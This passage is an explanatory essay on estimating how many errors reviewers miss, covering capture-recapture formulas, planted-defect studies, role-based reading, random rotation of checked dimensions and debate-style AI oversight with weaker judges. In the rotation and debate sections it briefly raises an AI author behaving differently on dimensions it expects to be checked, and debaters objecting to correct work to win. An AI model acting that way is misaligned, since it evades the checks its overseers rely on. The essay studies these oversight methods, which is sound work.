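The nine general-purpose systems together cost about two dollars per paper and caught 91 errors. Adding two commercial review tools, one of which cost about 50 dollars per paper, raised the total to 93. Pooling also takes a lot of reading time, because the eleven systems produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates. An AI judge matched comments to the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. He didn't check how many of the comments about other problems were right.

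### Estimating errors from the overlap between two reviewers

A second method needs no planted errors. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Software researchers apply this capture-recapture method to reviewers who work separately.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 24 errors, the second finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 16 of the first reviewer's 24 errors, or two thirds. If they also found two thirds of all the errors, the total is:

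$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{24 \times 20}{16} = 30$$

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors each reviewer found, and m is the number both found. Together they found 28 different errors, so an estimated two remain.

Now suppose the draft also has 15 errors in a dimension that neither reviewer checks, such as security.

| | Checked dimensions only | With 15 security errors |
|---|---|---|
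| Actual errors | 30 | 45 |
| Found by first reviewer | 24 | 24 |
| Found by second reviewer | 20 | 20 |
| Found by both | 16 | 16 |
| Estimated total | 30 | 30 |
| Errors actually left | 2 | 17 |

The 15 errors don't appear on either list, so they can't affect the estimate, and it would be the same if there were 1,500 of them. Planted errors can expose this gap. If reviewers normally catch 60% of security errors, they have only a 1% chance of missing all five planted ones. But this works only if whoever plants the errors thinks to include security errors.

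The estimate can also fail when both reviewers check everything. Suppose a draft has 20 easy errors that each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching, and 20 hard ones that each has a 10% chance of catching. On average, each reviewer finds 20 errors, and about 16 of these are found by both. The formula gives a total of about 24 errors instead of 40, because the overlap comes mostly from the easy ones.

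Reviewers who specialise produce the opposite problem. If one checks only fluency and the other only accuracy, their lists may not overlap, and the formula then requires dividing by zero. Chapman's version avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result. But if the two specialists find 18 and 12 errors with none in common, the estimate is 246 errors in total.

### How well the estimates work

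Briand and colleagues tested six versions of the method on requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects. Professionals at NASA had read the documents separately, so the researchers could group the professionals' defect lists to simulate teams of two or more. Most estimates were too low. The version they recommend, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others, typically underestimated the number of defects by 27% with three inspectors. They advise against relying on any version with fewer than four inspectors.

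El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, are more positive about using just two. In their simulations, Chapman's version led to better decisions about whether to reinspect a document than the usual practice of never reinspecting. These results are compatible, because an estimate can be too low and still show that a document needs another inspection.

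Reviewers beyond the second can cost a lot for the few extra defects they find. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite an experiment in which two inspectors found significantly more defects than one, but four found little more than two. A company that adds a third and fourth reviewer may be paying mainly for a better estimate of how many defects a draft contains. It could use the extra reviewers on a sample of drafts and one reviewer on the rest.

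Two reviewers who appear to have found 28 of 30 errors (93%) should also compare that result with past experience. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review in which software inspections found 57% of defects on average. The two may be unusually good, or they may have overlooked the same errors.

### A second reader needs different evidence

AI makes a second review easy to get, but running the same model again on the same document adds little. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents. For each document, AI models wrote an imaginary conversation in which a developer and an AI assistant agreed on what the design should do. Fresh sessions of one AI model then reviewed each document three times with the conversation and three times without it.

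| Planted defect | Caught with conversation | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| The document leaves out an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The document contradicts something agreed only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The defect is visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |

In one document, the developer had asked for chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design said five minutes. Someone who sees only the design can understand it fully and still approve the wrong limit. The 0.2% figure is low because Farrag discarded any contradiction that a reader could find without the conversation. But the study didn't screen omitted decisions this way, and access to the conversation clearly helped with those too.

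Farrag's counts can also be used to test capture-recapture, since the number of omitted decisions was known. Of the 141, the reviewer without the conversation found 79 in all three runs, 19 in one or two runs, and 43 in none. On average, each run found 88 omitted decisions, and two runs had about 82 in common. The capture-recapture formula then gives a total of about 95, of which the two runs had found 94. Anyone relying on that estimate would conclude that almost no omissions were left, when 47 remained.

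Giving the reviewer the conversation helped much more than repeating the review without it. In 140 cases where two runs without the conversation had missed an omission, a third such run found it in 11, and a run with the conversation found it in 121. Real conversations may help less than these, which stated each decision explicitly. The advantage held in conversations of about 10,000 words, where the reviewer still found 92% of the omissions.

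More elaborate reviews of the document alone did no better. Google's five-stage review tool found slightly fewer of the planted defects than a single review did, and took about nine minutes per document compared with less than two. Pooling three single reviews found more defects than the tool did, but left the developer with about 69 comments to read per document.

The study also suggests that planted errors may overstate how well a reviewer catches real ones. Farrag tested the reviewers on 11 documents, each with a real defect that developers had later corrected. The reviewer without the conversation found 4 of the 11, although it had caught 88% of the planted defects visible in a document. If it catches real defects at the lower rate, a team that used the 88% rate to estimate how many exist would get less than half the true number. With only 11 cases, the size of the gap is very uncertain.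 The real defects may also have been unusually hard to find, since they had survived until developers corrected them.

### Giving each reviewer a role

Another option is to have reviewers look for different things. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads as someone who will use the document. Basili, Green and colleagues tested this with software professionals at NASA in 1994 and 1995 in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*. One reviewer read a requirements document as a designer and sketched a design, another as a tester and wrote tests, and a third as a user and wrote a manual. Trying to write a test for each requirement can expose missing information that an ordinary reader might overlook.

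The professionals worked alone, and the researchers combined their results into imaginary teams of three.

| Documents | Defects found, usual method | Defects found, separate roles |
|---|---|---|
| 1994, general | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| 1994, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| 1995, general | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| 1995, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% |

Both differences in the 1995 study were statistically significant. But everyone used their usual method first and the roles two days later, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

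The gain may also have come from better reading instead of a better division of labour. On the general documents in 1995, individual reviewers found 24.6% of the defects with their usual method and 32.1% when they read in a role. If three reviewers work independently and all defects are equally hard to find, a team would find 57% with the usual method and 69% with roles. Better individual reading could therefore account for about 12 percentage points of the 14-point gain that the researchers observed.

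Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, tested whether the roles lead people to different defects. They assigned ten students to each role and found no significant difference in which defects each group found. Students found 24 defects in each of the two documents, including 10 that students in all three roles found. The experiment could have missed modest specialisation, because in the researchers' simulations the test reliably detected a difference only when a role raised the chance of finding its own kind of defect by more than about 30 percentage points.

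Regnell and colleagues also review earlier experiments, including some in which each reader looked for particular classes of defect. Of eight that compared assigned reading with ordinary or checklist reading, five favoured assigned reading, two found no significant benefit and one had mixed results. In the first of the eight, readers found more of the defects they were looking for and no fewer of the others, which is encouraging for a company that wants reviewers to concentrate on security. A later replication did not find this benefit.

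A team that divides up dimensions should record who is responsible for each. Otherwise the designer, tester and user might all assume that somebody else is checking privacy. If they do specialise, the overlap between their lists of errors is no longer a good guide to how many errors remain.

### Checking a random dimension each time

A team with only one reviewer per draft can divide up dimensions over time. Suppose a scribe's notes have four dimensions to check, and the reviewer checks one of them, chosen at random, in each note. The scribe makes the same kind of error in every note, such as leaving out allergies. If the reviewer catches it 60% of the time when checking the right dimension, the chance of catching it in any one note is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The chance of catching it at least once in ten notes is:

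$$1 - (1 - 0.15)^{10} = 0.80$$

The chance is 56% after five notes and 96% after twenty. If the reviewer always checked one of the other three dimensions, the chance would stay at zero. On average, rotation takes a quarter of the time needed to check all four dimensions, even if some take much longer to check than others.

Rotation is much better at discovering a recurring flaw than at correcting individual notes. It catches only 15% of instances, while a full check would catch 60%. When the reviewer first notices a missing allergy, somebody needs to check the earlier notes for the same problem. Otherwise most of the affected patients will still have incomplete records.

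The 80% figure also assumes that the flaw appears in every note. If it appears in one note in five, the chance of catching it within ten notes falls to 26%. The figure also assumes that repeated checks are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of recurring flaws on every check and never catches the other 40%. The chance of catching a flaw within ten notes is then 57%, and it can never exceed 60%. Farrag's AI reviewer found most omissions either every time or never, which is closer to this pattern than to independent checks.

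A regular cycle does better than random selection if nobody can exploit the schedule. Over ten notes, it checks each dimension two or three times, which raises the chance of catching the flaw to between 84% and 94%. Random selection makes the most sense when the author, human or AI, might behave differently on a dimension that the author expects a reviewer to check.

The team can also check dangerous dimensions more often. If the reviewer checks for omissions in half of the notes and divides the rest equally among the other three dimensions, the chance of catching a recurring omission within ten notes rises to 97%, but the chance of catching a recurring flaw in one of the others falls to 65%. The reviewer still won't check a dimension that nobody put on the list.

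### Debate and weaker reviewers

In AI oversight, the reviewer may know less than the system that produced the work. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate to address this. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Each system has an incentive to expose the other's errors.

A debater can point out omissions, such as refunds that a billing program never subtracts. But if both debaters are copies of a model that overlooks refunds, neither will mention them, and the judge will be in the same position as the two reviewers who never checked security. Rewarding a debater for winning also creates an incentive to object to correct work. Debate takes more work than a single review, since two systems have to prepare arguments and the judge has to check them.

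In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether weaker models can use this kind of help, though without running debates. Their main data came from 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix reported problems in open-source Python programs. Official tests, hidden from the coding agent, showed that 101 of the attempts were defective, and 76 of those had omissions. In one case, a function had to reject anything except `True` or `False`. The agent added a check for this, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the function still accepted 1.

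When reviewers saw only the changed code, they missed most omissions. In a small initial set, Llama-3.1-8B accepted all nine omissions, and GPT-4.1 caught 27%. The researchers then deleted a necessary piece of logic from each of 15 correct changes. Telling the reviewer what was missing raised Llama's detection rate from 7% to 100% and GPT-4.1's from 53% to 100%, so a weak judge can evidently use a correct objection.

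GPT-4.1 had much more trouble when some of the objections might be wrong. On real changes, the researchers gave reviewers an organised but unverified list of requirements and possible omissions. In the initial set, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the acceptable changes. A debate in which the judge can't check the claims could easily have the same problem.

The researchers next gave reviewers the results of the official tests. The table shows four of the six models on 122 other changes.

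| Reviewer | Defects caught, unverified list | Acceptable changes rejected | Defects caught, test results | Acceptable changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Larger models weren't consistently better reviewers, but every model was better at detecting defects when it had test results. However, the same tests had determined which changes counted as defective, so a reviewer could get a perfect score just by reading the results correctly. Guo and colleagues present this as an upper limit, because a company reviewing new code doesn't have the official tests.

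They also built a version that a company could use. An AI model wrote a test for each change, and the system kept the test only if the original program failed it. This was meant to ensure that the test checked the requested behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B reviewed the cases that automatic checks couldn't settle. The system caught 76% of defects but rejected 66% of acceptable changes, which programmers would then have to re-examine. Most of the false rejections came from Llama.

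The generated tests were weak evidence. Of the changes that failed their test, 82% were defective, compared with 74% of all changes in the set. Of those that passed, only 30% were correct, compared with 26% of all changes. The share of defective changes may have been slightly different among those that reached this stage, but a single passing test clearly didn't justify accepting a change.

Better tests would help, but only with the behaviour they cover. In the invoice example, an official test suite might check that customers can download their own invoices and that requests for missing invoices return an error. Unless it also checks what happens when a customer requests somebody else's invoice, the faulty code will pass every test, and a reviewer who relies on the results will approve it.
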